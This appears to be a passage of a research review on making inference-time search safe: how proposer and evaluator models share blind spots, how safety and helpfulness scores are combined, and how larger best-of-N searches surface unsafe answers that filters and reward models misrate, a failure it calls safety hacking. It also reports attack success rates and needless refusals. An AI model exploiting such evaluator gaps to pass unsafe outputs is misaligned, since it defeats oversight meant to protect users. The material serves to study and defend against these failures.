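Many systems use the same model to generate candidates and evaluate them. GPT-4o proposed and scored the actions in Koh and colleagues' main experiments, and Qwen2.5-72B wrote the drafts and chose among them in the AFlow test. A model that writes a dangerous step because it doesn't detect the danger may also miss it when evaluating the step.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidates are unsafe. The proposer wrote 40 of them because it didn't know about the hazard. It wrote the other 10 by chance and would recognise the problem on a second look. A judge from another model family that catches 80% of unsafe candidates of either kind would miss 10. The proposer, acting as judge, would catch the 10 chance errors and miss the other 40. In an ordinary test with unsafe answers written by many models, the two judges could score equally well.

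The evidence that evaluators miss the unsafe candidates their own model family tends to write is indirect and incomplete. Ye and colleagues' twelve biases include judges' tendency to favour answers they wrote themselves, and Malik and colleagues found a weaker version of this in reward models. Both concern a preference for a style of text, which is different from overlooking the same hazards. Christian and colleagues' results show that a reward model can share values with the model it was built on. This makes shared blind spots more plausible, but none of these experiments tested for them.

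Developers have a practical reason to choose a reward model from the same family as the model they are training. Malik and colleagues trained a Tulu model with reinforcement learning, using different reward models to score its answers. The Tulu model's average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before this training. Good reward models built on Tulu, with matching training data, raised it to about 60. Reward models built on Llama Instruct had higher benchmark scores but raised it only to between 54.5 and 56.4.

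The same reward models did well in search. In the best-of-16 test, those built on Llama Instruct reached average scores of 54.7 to 56.4, while the best of those built on Tulu reached 53.8. A developer who uses a reward model only to select answers may therefore be able to choose one with a different training history without losing task performance. But Llama Instruct and Tulu share a pretrained model, and Christian and colleagues found that differences in values begin in pretraining, so an evaluator with really different blind spots would probably have to come from another model family.

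## How can safety be written into the value estimate, and does it work?

Inherited values are an unreliable source of safety, so a designer who wants a search to prefer safe answers has to build safety into the value estimate. Suppose the evaluator gives each answer a helpfulness score $H$ and a safety score $S$, both between −1 and 1, with $S$ below zero for an unsafe answer. A search ranks candidates by a single number, so the designer needs a rule for combining the two scores.

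### Three rules for the same two answers

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. A filter removes every answer whose safety score is below a threshold, then ranks the rest by helpfulness. A combined reward, such as $R = S \cdot H + 2S$, where $S$ is the safety score and $H$ is the helpfulness score, counts helpfulness in favour of a safe answer and against an unsafe one.

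Suppose answer A is a plan that frees disk space quickly but deletes files another team may need, with $H = 0.9$ and $S = -0.2$. Answer B frees less space but doesn't touch anyone else's files, with $H = 0.3$ and $S = 0.6$.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.5 for each score | 0.35 | 0.45 | B |
| Weighted sum, 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety | 0.68 | 0.36 | A |
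| Filter at $S = 0$, then helpfulness | removed | 0.30 | B |
| Combined reward $S \cdot H + 2S$ | −0.58 | 1.38 | B |

With the weighted sum, A wins once the weight on helpfulness passes 4/7, or about 0.57, and the scores don't show which weight is right. Equal weights can also make the search return a harmful answer to a harmful request. A detailed harmful answer with $H = 1$ and $S = -0.9$ gets 0.05, while a refusal with $H = -1$ and $S = 1$ gets 0.

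The filter needs a threshold rather than a weight. If the threshold were −0.3 instead of 0, A would pass and win on helpfulness. The filter also ignores how safe an answer is once it has passed, and it lets through any unsafe answer that the evaluator mislabels as safe. At least one such error becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows. If every candidate fails, the designer has to decide whether the system refuses or samples again. In a tree search, a filter can stop an unsafe branch before the search uses more computation on it, but a false alarm permanently removes a good branch.

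Some systems combine these rules. *VisuoAlign* (Li, Zhao and Liu, 2025), a method for models that read images as well as text, uses a weighted sum as the reward in the tree search that generates its training data, though the paper doesn't report the weights. When the model answers users, it drops any reasoning step with a risk score above 0.5 and subtracts a risk penalty from the scores of the others. Attacks succeeded 33% of the time with the best settings, 50% with the risk threshold at 0.9, and 45% with a penalty a third as large. The experiments didn't measure helpfulness, so they don't show whether stricter settings would reduce it.

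### Choosing the weight from data

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) presents LARA, a method that sets the safety weight by calibration instead of by hand. It uses a reward model and a cost model, which scores harm. The goal is to raise the reward while keeping the average cost under a limit and staying reasonably close to what the proposer would have written anyway. In the standard form of such a problem, the score of an answer $y$ becomes

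$$R_\lambda(y) = R(y) - \lambda\, C(y), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

where $R$ is the reward, $C$ is the cost and $\lambda$ is the price of a unit of cost. This is still a weighted sum, but finding $\lambda$ is a convex problem in a single variable, which a computer can solve on a small set of calibration prompts. Any search that takes a score can then use the result.

Suppose a developer calibrates best-of-N on 100 prompts, with a cost of 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. On 80 prompts, the most helpful answer is safe. On the other 20, an unsafe answer is more helpful than the best safe one by 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and so on up to 1.00. If the limit is five unsafe answers in 100, $\lambda$ has to be 0.75, so that unsafe answers win only on the five prompts where their lead is largest. If the cost is the negative of the safety score, answers A and B also tie at this value of $\lambda$.

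In the example, the search keeps the average within the limit, but the remaining unsafe answers are on the prompts where being unsafe helps most. For harmful requests, these could be the most detailed harmful answers. A limit on the average therefore suits mild harms better than severe ones, for which a developer would want a limit on every answer.

LARA improved the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness with several search methods. Best-of-N did best among the methods that don't change the model's weights, and came close to methods that fine-tune the model.

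### Conditions for a combined reward

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, derived the combined reward from three conditions:

1. Every safe answer gets a higher reward than every unsafe one.
2. More helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers the reward of an unsafe one.
3. At some fixed level of safety, differences in reward equal differences in helpfulness, and at some fixed level of helpfulness, they equal differences in safety. The search then behaves like an ordinary search when only one of the two varies.

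They also assumed that the effect of helpfulness on the reward depends only on safety, and called this effect $F(S)$. They proved that the second and third conditions then hold only for functions of the form

$$R(H,S) = F(S)\,H + S - C_2\,F(S) + c$$

where $C_2$ is the fixed level of helpfulness in the third condition and $c$ is a constant. $F$ has to be positive for safe answers, negative for unsafe ones, zero at $S = 0$, and equal to 1 at the fixed level of safety. A weighted sum breaks the second condition because its $F$ is the same positive weight for every answer.

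With $F(S) = S$, $C_2 = -1$ and $c = 0$, the formula becomes $R = S \cdot H + 2S$, or $S(H+2)$. Since $H + 2$ lies between 1 and 3, the reward has the same sign as $S$, so the first condition holds too.

STAIR's evaluator labels each answer as safe or unsafe, so $S$ is either 1 or −1. Safe answers then get $H + 2$ and unsafe ones get $-(H+2)$. This ranks safe answers in the same order as a filter would. Unlike a filter, it also gives unsafe answers graded scores, which the search can average into the values of earlier steps.

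With finer safety scores, the rules can rank even safe answers differently. If a third answer had $H = 0.9$ and $S = 0.1$, a filter would rank it above B, but the combined reward would give it 0.29 and B 1.38. This reward could push a search towards overly cautious answers.

The second condition makes sense for harmful requests, where a more useful answer does more damage, but it fits side effects less well. Suppose two plans both delete a colleague's backups, and only one frees the disk space the user needs. The combined reward is higher for the plan that fails to free the space, even though both plans do the same harm.

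### Search that makes training data and search that answers

Zhang and colleagues used their tree search to train the proposer, not to answer users. They first fine-tuned two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, on nearly 20,000 answers that GPT-4o had rewritten as titled reasoning steps followed by a final answer. Some of these answers refused harmful requests and explained why.

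The fine-tuned model then ran Monte Carlo tree search on 5,000 safety prompts and 5,000 ordinary ones. Each expansion added four new steps, and each search had a budget of 200. The same model rated every final answer for helpfulness, from 1 to 5, and for safety. The search passed the combined reward back up the tree.

The team next paired steps that continued the same partial answer but had very different values. It trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the higher-valued step relative to the other. It then repeated the search and training twice with the improved model.

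StrongReject tests whether a model gives useful help with harmful requests. Its scores below are averages over two kinds of attack, and 1 is the safest. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4's. GSM8k is a set of grade-school math problems.

| Model | StrongReject safety | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 0.41 | 25.6% | 85.6% |
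| Llama, after learning the step format | 0.65 | 31.2% | 86.1% |
| Llama, after three rounds of search and training | 0.88 | 38.7% | 87.6% |
| Qwen, original | 0.38 | 20.1% | 87.5% |
| Qwen, after learning the step format | 0.74 | 20.3% | 84.6% |
| Qwen, after three rounds of search and training | 0.85 | 26.3% | 85.8% |

Both models became much safer and more helpful, apart from a small loss in mathematics for Qwen. However, about half of Llama's safety gain and three quarters of Qwen's came from the fine-tuning that taught the step format, rather than from the search and its reward. Zhang and colleagues also tested alternatives to step-level training and to repeated rounds, but none of their ablations replaced the combined reward with a weighted sum, a filter or helpfulness alone. The results therefore show that the method works as a whole, but not whether its reward is better than those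 alternatives.

To guide the search for answers to users, the team trained a PRM on 70,000 pairs of partial and complete answers from the same search trees. Unlike the PRMs trained on mathematics, its labels reflect safety, because the values in the trees came from the combined reward. Best-of-N and beam search with this PRM each raised Llama's StrongReject score by about 0.06 and its AlpacaEval win rate by more than three percentage points. With beam search the score reached 0.94, about the same as Claude 3.5's. This gain was much smaller than the rise from 0.41 to 0.88 during training, but it halved the remaining gap to a perfect score.

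### One unsafe leaf on a good branch

STAIR passes safety back up the tree as part of the reward, but *PRISM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) keeps each safety score at the step that received it. PRISM trains image-reading models to reason in four stages: analyse the request, describe the image, reason about the two together, and answer. Its tree search also produces 10,000 preference pairs as training data. GPT-4o scores the safety of each step. Helpfulness scores come from comparing a step with a reference solution to an ordinary visual problem, and PRISM passes only the helpfulness scores up the tree.

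This is because, if the model describes an image accurately and then gives a harmful answer, passing the penalty back lowers the value of the description. Training on that value would teach the model to avoid a correct step.

For example, suppose an agent has to free disk space and can start by listing the largest files or by asking for a bigger disk. Listing the files leads to four plans. Three are safe and helpful, with a helpfulness score of $H = 0.5$, and one deletes a colleague's backups but gets the top helpfulness score, $H = 1$. Asking for a bigger disk leads to four safe but unhelpful plans ($H = -0.5$). With STAIR's reward, each of the three safe, helpful plans gets 2.5, the deletion gets −3 and each unhelpful plan gets 1.5.

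| What the first step receives | List the largest files | Ask for a bigger disk |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the combined reward | 1.125 | 1.5 |
| Average helpfulness, with safety kept at the final plan | 0.625 | −0.5 |
| Best combined reward below it | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Under the first rule, one unsafe plan makes the better first step look worse. The search corrects this if it runs enough simulations. With STAIR's exploration constant of 1.5, it would visit the weaker branch five more times before returning to the better one, where further visits would mostly go to the safe plans. Five visits are a small share of 200 simulations, but a search with only 10 might end before it returns.

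Under the second rule, the good first step keeps its lead. But the search also passes up the deletion's high helpfulness score, so the unsafe plan makes its branch look more attractive. This does no harm if the search checks safety again when it picks a final plan. But if a branch led only to unsafe plans, the search could use most of its budget there before rejecting them all. PRISM mostly avoids the problem because its reference solutions exist only for benign requests, so harmful requests have no helpfulness score to pass up. An agent that could complete a legitimate task through a harmful shortcut would need both helpfulness and safety scores.

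The third rule suits a planner that can pick any finished plan, since one bad plan among several good ones doesn't matter if the search never chooses it. An agent that acts on the first step and then lets the proposer continue without further search can't choose which plan it ends up with. The average suits that agent better because it reflects the chance of ending up with the unsafe plan.

Li and colleagues tested their choice by training the image-reading model Qwen2-VL in different ways. They measured how often attacks succeeded on two test sets, and they measured general ability on MM-Vet v2, a benchmark of ordinary visual tasks on which the original model scored 54.4.

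| Training | Attacks that succeeded, first set | Attacks that succeeded, second set | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step format only | 13.2% | 30.1% | 38.5 |
| Tree search, safety passed up the tree | 5.1% | 11.0% | 43.1 |
| Tree search, safety kept at its own step | 0.4% | 6.0% | 48.9 |

Keeping each safety score at its own step was better on every measure, which fits the argument about blame. But this is one comparison on one model, and it doesn't test STAIR, which rates only final answers and combines safety with helpfulness before passing scores up the tree. The search also generated training data, so the result doesn't show which rule is better when a search chooses an answer for a user.

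PRISM also searches when answering, with the model scoring its own steps. Beam search with eight times the usual computation raised the share of safe answers to 90% on a set of difficult harmful requests.

### A safety classifier as the step scorer

A designer could put an existing safety classifier into the search instead of training one. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *SAFFRON-1*, with Llama 3 8B as the proposer. The evaluator was Llama Guard 3 1B, a small Meta model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. They ran a strong attack on the proposer and let the proposer write up to 32 tokens of its answer. They compared the methods at equal computation, measured in TFLOP (trillions of arithmetic operations).

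With about 90 TFLOP of compute, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time with best-of-N, 70% with beam search and 80% with Monte Carlo tree search. In mathematics, the more elaborate searches usually do better than best-of-N.

Qiu and colleagues' main explanation is the computation needed to call the classifier for every continuation instead of once per finished answer. For example, a beam search that keeps eight branches and considers ten possible next tokens for each, over 32 tokens, needs 2,560 calls, compared with 8 for best-of-8. With that many calls, even a small classifier uses a lot of computation. When the team raised the number of continuations per branch in a beam search from two to four, attack success fell from 78% to 56%, but computation rose from 122 to 320 TFLOP.

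They also point out that safety questions are open-ended, so a search can't check its answers by majority vote as it can in mathematics. That removes one advantage of tree search, but it doesn't explain why tree search does worse than best-of-N, which didn't use voting in this experiment either. Tree search may also do worse because it relies much more on judgements of sentence fragments, which a classifier trained on whole responses may judge poorly.

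To reduce computation, Qiu and colleagues built a scorer that rates every possible next token in one call. It reads the text so far and returns one number for each token in the vocabulary. In the example above, this cuts 2,560 calls to 256.

The scorer learned to predict Llama Guard's scores from four million examples, each scoring the beginning of an existing response. The training text contains only one next token at each point, so the scorer learned from that token's score and had to generalise to the rest. It gets no training signal for tokens that never appear in the text, and its predictions for them could be arbitrary, so the search excludes them. The search also considers only tokens to which the proposer assigns a reasonably high probability, which keeps the answer readable. Branches that begin with the same words share the stored computation for those words.

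| Method, equal computation | Attack success, HEx-PHI | Attack success, Ai2 Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 89.7% | 66.0% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 79.4% | 43.5% |
| Beam search | 75.8% | 41.5% |
| Best-of-N | 58.2% | 28.5% |
| Beam search with the one-call scorer | 40.9% | 17.5% |

The one-call scorer needed about 60 TFLOP to bring attack success down to about 40%, while the best competing method needed about 190. Tree search can therefore beat best-of-N on safety if scoring takes little enough compute. But with 64 branches, the attack still succeeded on 34% of the HEx-PHI requests.

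This evaluator has no task term, so only the proposer's own preferences keep the answers useful. That may be enough for harmful requests, but the experiments didn't include ordinary ones.

### Scoring safety alone in a household agent

*SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a search scores only safety during an ordinary task. In its simulated homes, a robot agent carries out instructions such as cleaning an electric fan with a wet paper towel. The safety rules for that task include switching the fan off before wiping it and turning off the tap afterwards. The experiment measured how often the agent finished the task (task success) and how often it did so without breaking a safety rule (safe success).

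One of their baselines, lookahead, is a small search. The agent proposes two actions, the simulator runs each one and then restores the scene, and the same model rates the safety of each result from 0 to 1. The agent takes the action with the higher rating. Another baseline is a filter, in which the model checks each proposed action and asks for a new one if it looks unsafe.

| Method | Task success, 32 test tasks | Safe success, 32 test tasks | Task success, unfamiliar target objects | Safe success, unfamiliar target objects |
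|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 65.6% | 3.1% | 80.3% | 4.8% |
| Filter by the same model | 60.7% | 7.1% | 65.1% | 8.2% |
| Lookahead scored on safety | 21.9% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 4.4% |
| SafeBranch training | 59.4% | 28.1% | 69.4% | 46.9% |

Lookahead lost most of the task success and did not improve safety. Task success probably fell because a harmless action that achieves nothing can get the same safety rating as one that makes progress. Safety probably did not improve because 244 of the 321 safety conditions in the full benchmark apply only at the end of a task, like turning off the tap. Like WebDreamer, a search that looks one action ahead misses hazards that appear later.

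The filter improved safety slightly but lowered task success by 5 points on the test tasks and 15 points on the tasks with unfamiliar target objects. The same model proposed and evaluated the actions, so it may miss the same problems in both roles.

SafeBranch uses branches to train the proposer and runs no evaluator after training. When the simulator detects a broken safety rule, the system returns to the step that caused it. GPT-4o explains the problem, and the agent proposes a safer action. The system then deletes the explanation and trains the agent to prefer the safe action to the unsafe one. Both actions start from the same situation, so the comparison isolates the choice that made the difference.

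After training on 475 such pairs, the agent safely completed 9 of the 32 test tasks, compared with 1 before, while its total completions fell from 21 to 19. Ten of those 19 were still unsafe, and in nine of those ten the agent left a hazard behind. The method also needs rules that a program can check and an environment that can return to an earlier state.

### The cost in helpfulness and needless refusals

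Li and colleagues applied PRISM to five models, which gives the broadest measurements of how much safety training with a search reduces ordinary ability. They measured attack success on a set of difficult harmful requests that combine several images.

| Base model | Attack success, before → after | General ability, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.8% → 20.0% | 13.1 → 20.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 63.0% → 16.0% | 20.9 → 27.9 |
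| Qwen2-VL | 78.0% → 11.3% | 54.4 → 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.2% → 6.3% | 59.0 → 49.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 12.8% → 2.7% | 66.0 → 62.5 |

The weaker LLaVA models improved on ordinary tasks, perhaps because half of the first-stage training data consisted of worked solutions to benign problems. All three Qwen models did worse, and Qwen2.5-VL lost almost ten points. A developer who starts from a capable model should therefore expect some loss of ability, though it can be much smaller than with other kinds of safety training. Two earlier methods cut Qwen2-VL's score from 54.4 to 17.7 and 12.9.

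A general ability score doesn't show how often a model refuses harmless requests, and there is little evidence on this. The XSTest benchmark contains both harmful requests and harmless ones that look dangerous. Zhang and colleagues used only the harmful ones in the STAIR experiments, so the rise in Llama's refusal rate on XSTest from 88% to 99% doesn't show whether needless refusals also rose.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen on InfoFlow, which measures whether a model's judgements about sharing private information agree with people's. In the last round of training, Qwen's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76, while its refusals of toxic requests from real conversations rose from 68% to 81%. They attributed a much larger drop on InfoFlow under a competing method to needless refusals of harmless privacy questions. Such refusals may also explain Qwen's smaller drop, although it still scored higher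 than before any training.

Qiu and colleagues compared a few SAFFRON-1 answers with those of a model fine-tuned to resist the same attack. The fine-tuned model began 77% of its answers with the same refusal sentence, while the search produced more varied replies and sometimes suggested where the user could find help. All the requests were harmful, so the comparison covers the quality of refusals but not how often the search would refuse a legitimate request.

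## Does a safety-aware evaluator still hold when the search gets larger?

Every method of including safety in the score depends on the evaluator recognising unsafe candidates, and no evaluator does this perfectly. A larger search generates more candidates, so it is more likely to produce an unsafe one that the evaluator mistakes for safe. Whether the user receives that candidate depends on how the search ranks it against the others that look safe.

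### A filter's mistakes and the ranking that follows

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) studied best-of-N with a safety filter in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. A reward model ranks only the answers that a learned safety model has passed, and if none pass, the system returns no answer. "Safety hacking" is their term for returning an answer that passes the filter but is unsafe.

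The system returns an unsafe answer only if the filter lets unsafe answers through (contamination) and the reward model then ranks one of them above every safe answer that passed. Amplification is the increase in how often this happens compared with picking at random from the same pool. If 1% of the answers that pass are unsafe, a random pick is unsafe 1% of the time, however many answers ($N$) the system samples. Ranking can raise or lower that rate, and a larger $N$ strengthens the effect, as with any best-of-N selection.

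What matters is which group more often produces the very highest reward scores, called the upper tail. Let $\Psi_A(t)$ be the probability that one answer from the proposer is safe, passes the filter and gets a reward score above $t$. Let $\Psi_B(t)$ be the same probability for an unsafe answer. If no safe answer scores above $t$ and at least one unsafe answer does, the search must return an unsafe one. So for any $t$,

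$$P(\text{unsafe}) \;\ge\; (1-\Psi_A(t))^N - (1-\Psi_A(t)-\Psi_B(t))^N$$

The first term is the chance that none of the $N$ samples is a safe answer that scores above $t$. The second is the chance that no passing answer, safe or unsafe, scores above $t$. Suppose safe answers never score above 5, while 1% of the proposer's samples are unsafe answers that pass the filter and score above 5. The bound is then 63% at $N = 100$ and 99% at $N = 500$.

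Some safe answers usually score high too, so Wachi and colleagues also prove a more general condition. The chance of returning an unsafe answer approaches 100% as $N$ grows if $t$ can be raised with $N$ so that the expected number of safe answers scoring above $t$, $N\Psi_A(t)$, falls to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones, $N\Psi_B(t)$, grows without limit.

They illustrate this with a simulation in which 39% of candidates are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. The true reward is 0.8 for safe candidates and 0.2 for unsafe ones. The reward model adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe candidates and 1.0 for unsafe ones. A safe candidate therefore needs an error of six standard deviations to score above 2, which happens about once in a billion tries. An unsafe one needs an error of 1.8 standard deviations,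 which happens about 4% of the time. The search picked an unsafe candidate 2.3% of the time at $N = 1$ and 99.96% of the time at $N = 8{,}192$.

When Wachi and colleagues gave both groups the same error of 0.2, unsafe selections fell to zero by $N = 32$. A larger search can therefore be safer than a small one when the reward model gives its highest scores to safe answers.

### Why a low average error is not enough

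Developers usually judge a filter by its error on typical answers, but a search returns an untypical one. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with two possible answers. The proposer writes the unsafe one with probability $\varepsilon$, and the filter wrongly scores it exactly at the threshold $b$. The reward model overrates it slightly, by $\xi$, and makes no other mistakes. The root-mean-square errors are then $b\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for the filter and $\xi\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for the reward model, and they shrink towards zero as the unsafe answer becomes rarer. But a search that draws $N$ samples returns the unsafe answer whenever it is among them, which happens with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$.

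With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $b = 0.95$ and $\xi = 0.1$, the typical error is 0.03 for the filter and 0.003 for the reward model. Both would look excellent in a test, but with 3,000 samples the search returns the unsafe answer 95% of the time. This artificial case shows that a low average error can't rule out such a failure, but not that real filters fail this way.

### One pool of answers, two reward models

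To see how much of this happens with real models, Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 714 test prompts from three collections of harmful requests. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers with a strict threshold. The reward model was Beaver, trained on preferences about helpfulness by a project that trains a separate model on harm. A third model, the HarmBench classifier, classified whether the selected answer was actually unsafe.

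They then replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and reranked the same answers. The percentages below cover only cases where at least one answer passed the filter.

| | One sample | 256 samples, Beaver | 256 samples, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answer selected | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| No safe answer had passed | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe answer outscored the safe ones | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |

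The last two columns have the same candidates, filter decisions and HarmBench labels, so they also have the same share of unsafe answers in the pool and the same number of cases with no safe answer to choose. Only the ranking differed, so the gap between 13.4% and 6.8% must come from the reward model. Comparing two complete systems could not isolate the ranking this way, because complete systems also differ in what they propose and filter out.

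Beaver's result fits the theory, since its highest scores went more often to unsafe answers, while Skywork's went more often to safe ones. As $N$ grew, the answers selected with Beaver scored higher with Beaver but lower with GPT-5 mini, which rated them for both safety and usefulness.

The increase with Beaver was much smaller than in the simulation, from 9.1% to 13.4% over a 256-fold increase in samples. That is worrying but far from certainty. All the prompts were harmful requests, so the experiment provides little evidence about side effects in legitimate tasks. Skywork's lower figure and its trend may not hold at larger $N$, where rarer answers are more likely to appear.

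Wachi and colleagues repeated the test with Google's ShieldGemma as the filter and Beaver as the reward model. Among requests that got an answer, unsafe selections rose from 12.1% to 14.8%, a smaller increase than before. But the share of requests for which no answer passed fell from 14.2% to 1.3%, so unsafe selections rose more as a share of all requests, from roughly 10% to 15%. As with a task-only check on harmful requests, a larger search more often finds an answer that passes.

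### Violations the evaluator predicts and violations it misses

The same question arises for robots, where an unsafe choice is usually a side effect. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements of a robot arm. At each decision, the model proposes $N$ short movements. An evaluator, called the verifier, simulates each one for five control steps and gives it a safety score between −1 and 0 and a task score between −1 and 1. The robot carries out the movement with the highest average of the two scores, then plans again.

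They distinguish two ways in which this rule can pick an unsafe movement. One is an accepted unsafe choice, where the verifier predicts the violation but the task score outweighs the penalty. Suppose a movement brushes a person's hand in one of its five steps, which gives it a safety score of −0.2, and its task score is 0.5, so its average is 0.15. A harmless movement with a safety score of 0 and a task score of 0.2 averages only 0.10, so the robot picks the movement that brushes the hand. This can happen even if the simulation is perfect.

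In a missed unsafe choice, the verifier predicts no violation, but the movement causes one. If the verifier overestimates the distance to the hand by ten centimetres, the same movement gets a safety score of 0 and an average of 0.25. Changing the weights or adding a filter can prevent accepted unsafe choices but not missed ones, because a missed one already has the safety score of a harmless movement.

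Khattar and colleagues tested 60 cases from LIBERO-Safety, a simulated benchmark in which a robot must avoid obstacles and human hands and grasp objects correctly. They ran each case ten times per setting. They gave the verifier three faults: random errors of about ten centimetres in the predicted positions of objects, a simulated arm that responds too weakly to commands, and one that responds too strongly. They left the real environment unchanged.

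| Over all 60 cases | Violations | Task completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate, no selection | 10.3% | 43.8% |
| 75 candidates, faulty verifiers | 9.1% | 47.0% |
| 75 candidates, perfect verifier | 4.5% | 49.8% |

On average, the larger search was slightly safer than no search even with a faulty verifier, but it reduced violations only about a fifth as much as it did with a perfect verifier. A perfect verifier misses no unsafe choices, so the violations that remained with it (4.5%) occurred because the task score outweighed the penalty or the model had proposed no safe movement.

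Khattar and colleagues acknowledge that they picked out the groups with the most striking results after seeing the data. In a banana-placing task, violations rose from 40% at $N = 5$ to 80% at $N = 50$, but that is a change from four episodes to eight. In the hardest tasks near human hands, with the arm that responds too strongly, violations rose from 10% at $N = 30$ to 18% at $N = 75$. That pattern persisted with more repetitions, at 13% and 20%, while a similar pattern in an obstacle-avoidance group weakened. These cases show that a larger search can make a robot less safe, but the averages suggest that this was not the usual outcome.

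### Missed choices as the search grows

Khattar and colleagues also tested a safety-first rule, which removes every movement with a predicted violation and then picks the one with the highest task score. Wachi and colleagues studied the same filter-then-rank design. Khattar and colleagues applied the rule to saved decisions from 40 of the cases, with the errors in object position. The rule never picks a movement with a predicted violation, so every unsafe movement it picked was a missed one. It picked an unsafe movement in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 with 75.

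Part of that increase may come from decisions that the smaller search skipped. With five candidates, there were 268 decisions at which no movement looked safe, so the rule picked nothing, and Khattar and colleagues left those decisions out of the count. With 75 candidates there were none. The larger search therefore acted in 268 situations where the smaller one would have stopped, and some of the 66 additional unsafe decisions probably came from these. A larger search can still cause harm this way, much like the falling number of unanswered requests with ShieldGemma, but this doesn't show that the ranking became worse at any given decision.

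With the faulty simulated arms, missed unsafe choices rose from 17 to 50 for the weak arm and from 16 to 42 for the strong one as $N$ grew. These counts come from the weighted average, which always picks a movement, and the number of decisions barely changed. Missed unsafe choices could rise while total violations fell slightly because more candidates give the verifier more ways to avoid the dangers it predicts. A growing share of the remaining violations are therefore ones it doesn't predict.

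### Staying close to what the proposer would write

One remedy is to limit how strongly the search can favour a few high-scoring answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that with an imperfect reward model, best-of-N gets worse once $N$ passes a certain point. The paper proposes an alternative that rejects candidates at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores, so that the final distribution of answers stays fairly close to the proposer's own. The quality of this method provably does not decline as $N$ grows, and it did not decline in tests on grade-school mathematics, where best-of-N improved and then declined with more samples.

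Wachi and colleagues applied this idea to the answers that pass a safety filter. Their method caps extreme reward scores, gives each passing answer a weight proportional to $\max(0, \tilde r - \lambda)$, where $\tilde r$ is the capped score, and draws one answer at random according to the weights. A setting $\beta$ controls how even the weights are, and the method chooses $\lambda$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. For four answers scoring 4, 2, 1 and 1, a $\beta$ of 2 gives probabilities of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%. A $\beta$ of 0.5 gives the top answer 100%, the same as ordinary best-of-N.

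The guarantee for this kind of method is

$$|u' - \kappa| \le \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

where $\kappa$ is the unsafe share of the answers that pass the filter and $u'$ is the unsafe share of those returned. $C$ measures how far the method departs from a random pick among the passing answers, and it equals 1 for a random pick. $N$ does not appear, so more samples can't weaken the guarantee. It can be a loose one, though. In the simulation, $\kappa$ is 2.5% and $C$ can be as high as 5, which would allow an unsafe share of up to 34%. The measured share stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every $N$ up to 8,192.

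The method can't remove unsafe answers that the filter has already accepted, and it loses some of the benefit of a good ranking. With Skywork at $N = 256$, it returned an unsafe answer 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for best-of-N. A developer who doesn't know which kind of reward model they have could reasonably use the method as a precaution despite the higher rate, but one who has tested the reward model's top scores might not.

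### Softer selection

A simpler version draws a candidate with probability proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its score. It almost always picks the top candidate when $\beta$ is large and picks at random when $\beta = 0$. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that this can help because the highest score in a large sample tends to belong to a candidate whose score is too high by luck, just as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overestimated the item most.

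They also proved that, for best-of-N and several related methods, true quality either moves in one direction as selection becomes stronger or reverses direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, there is one best setting, which their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds using samples whose true quality is known. Such samples are harder to get for safety than for mathematics. If only one answer in a thousand is unsafe and passes the filter, people would have to label thousands of answers to see how the reward model scores such cases.

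Khattar and colleagues tried softer selection on the robot with 75 candidates and four values of $\beta$. The table gives the setting they highlight for each fault:

| Verifier's fault | Violations, top score | Violations, softer selection | Safe completion, top score | Safe completion, softer selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in object positions | 9.8% | 8.2% | 44.5% | 45.8% |
| Arm too weak | 7.8% | 5.2% | 48.7% | 53.0% |
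| Arm too strong | 9.5% | 7.2% | 47.8% | 52.2% |

The best $\beta$ was different for each fault (2, 16 and 8), and the softest selection lost most of the gain. These settings were chosen on the same cases used to report the gains, so the gains are probably somewhat optimistic. Avoiding the verifier's mistakes can't be the only way softer selection helps, because with both faulty arms it completed more tasks safely than always taking the top score from a perfect verifier (49.8%). The scores cover only the next five control steps, so the highest-scoring option may not be the best choice over a whole task even when the scores are accurate.

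### Changing the weights

If a fault damages one score more than the other, the search could rely less on the damaged score. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) gives a method for combining several evaluators, with weights fitted to a small set of examples whose true reward is known. The paper also shows why adding evaluators may not help much. In a simple case where all evaluators are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of 0.5, four evaluators are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and adding more can never make them equivalent to more than two. Evaluators from the same model family may well have correlated errors.

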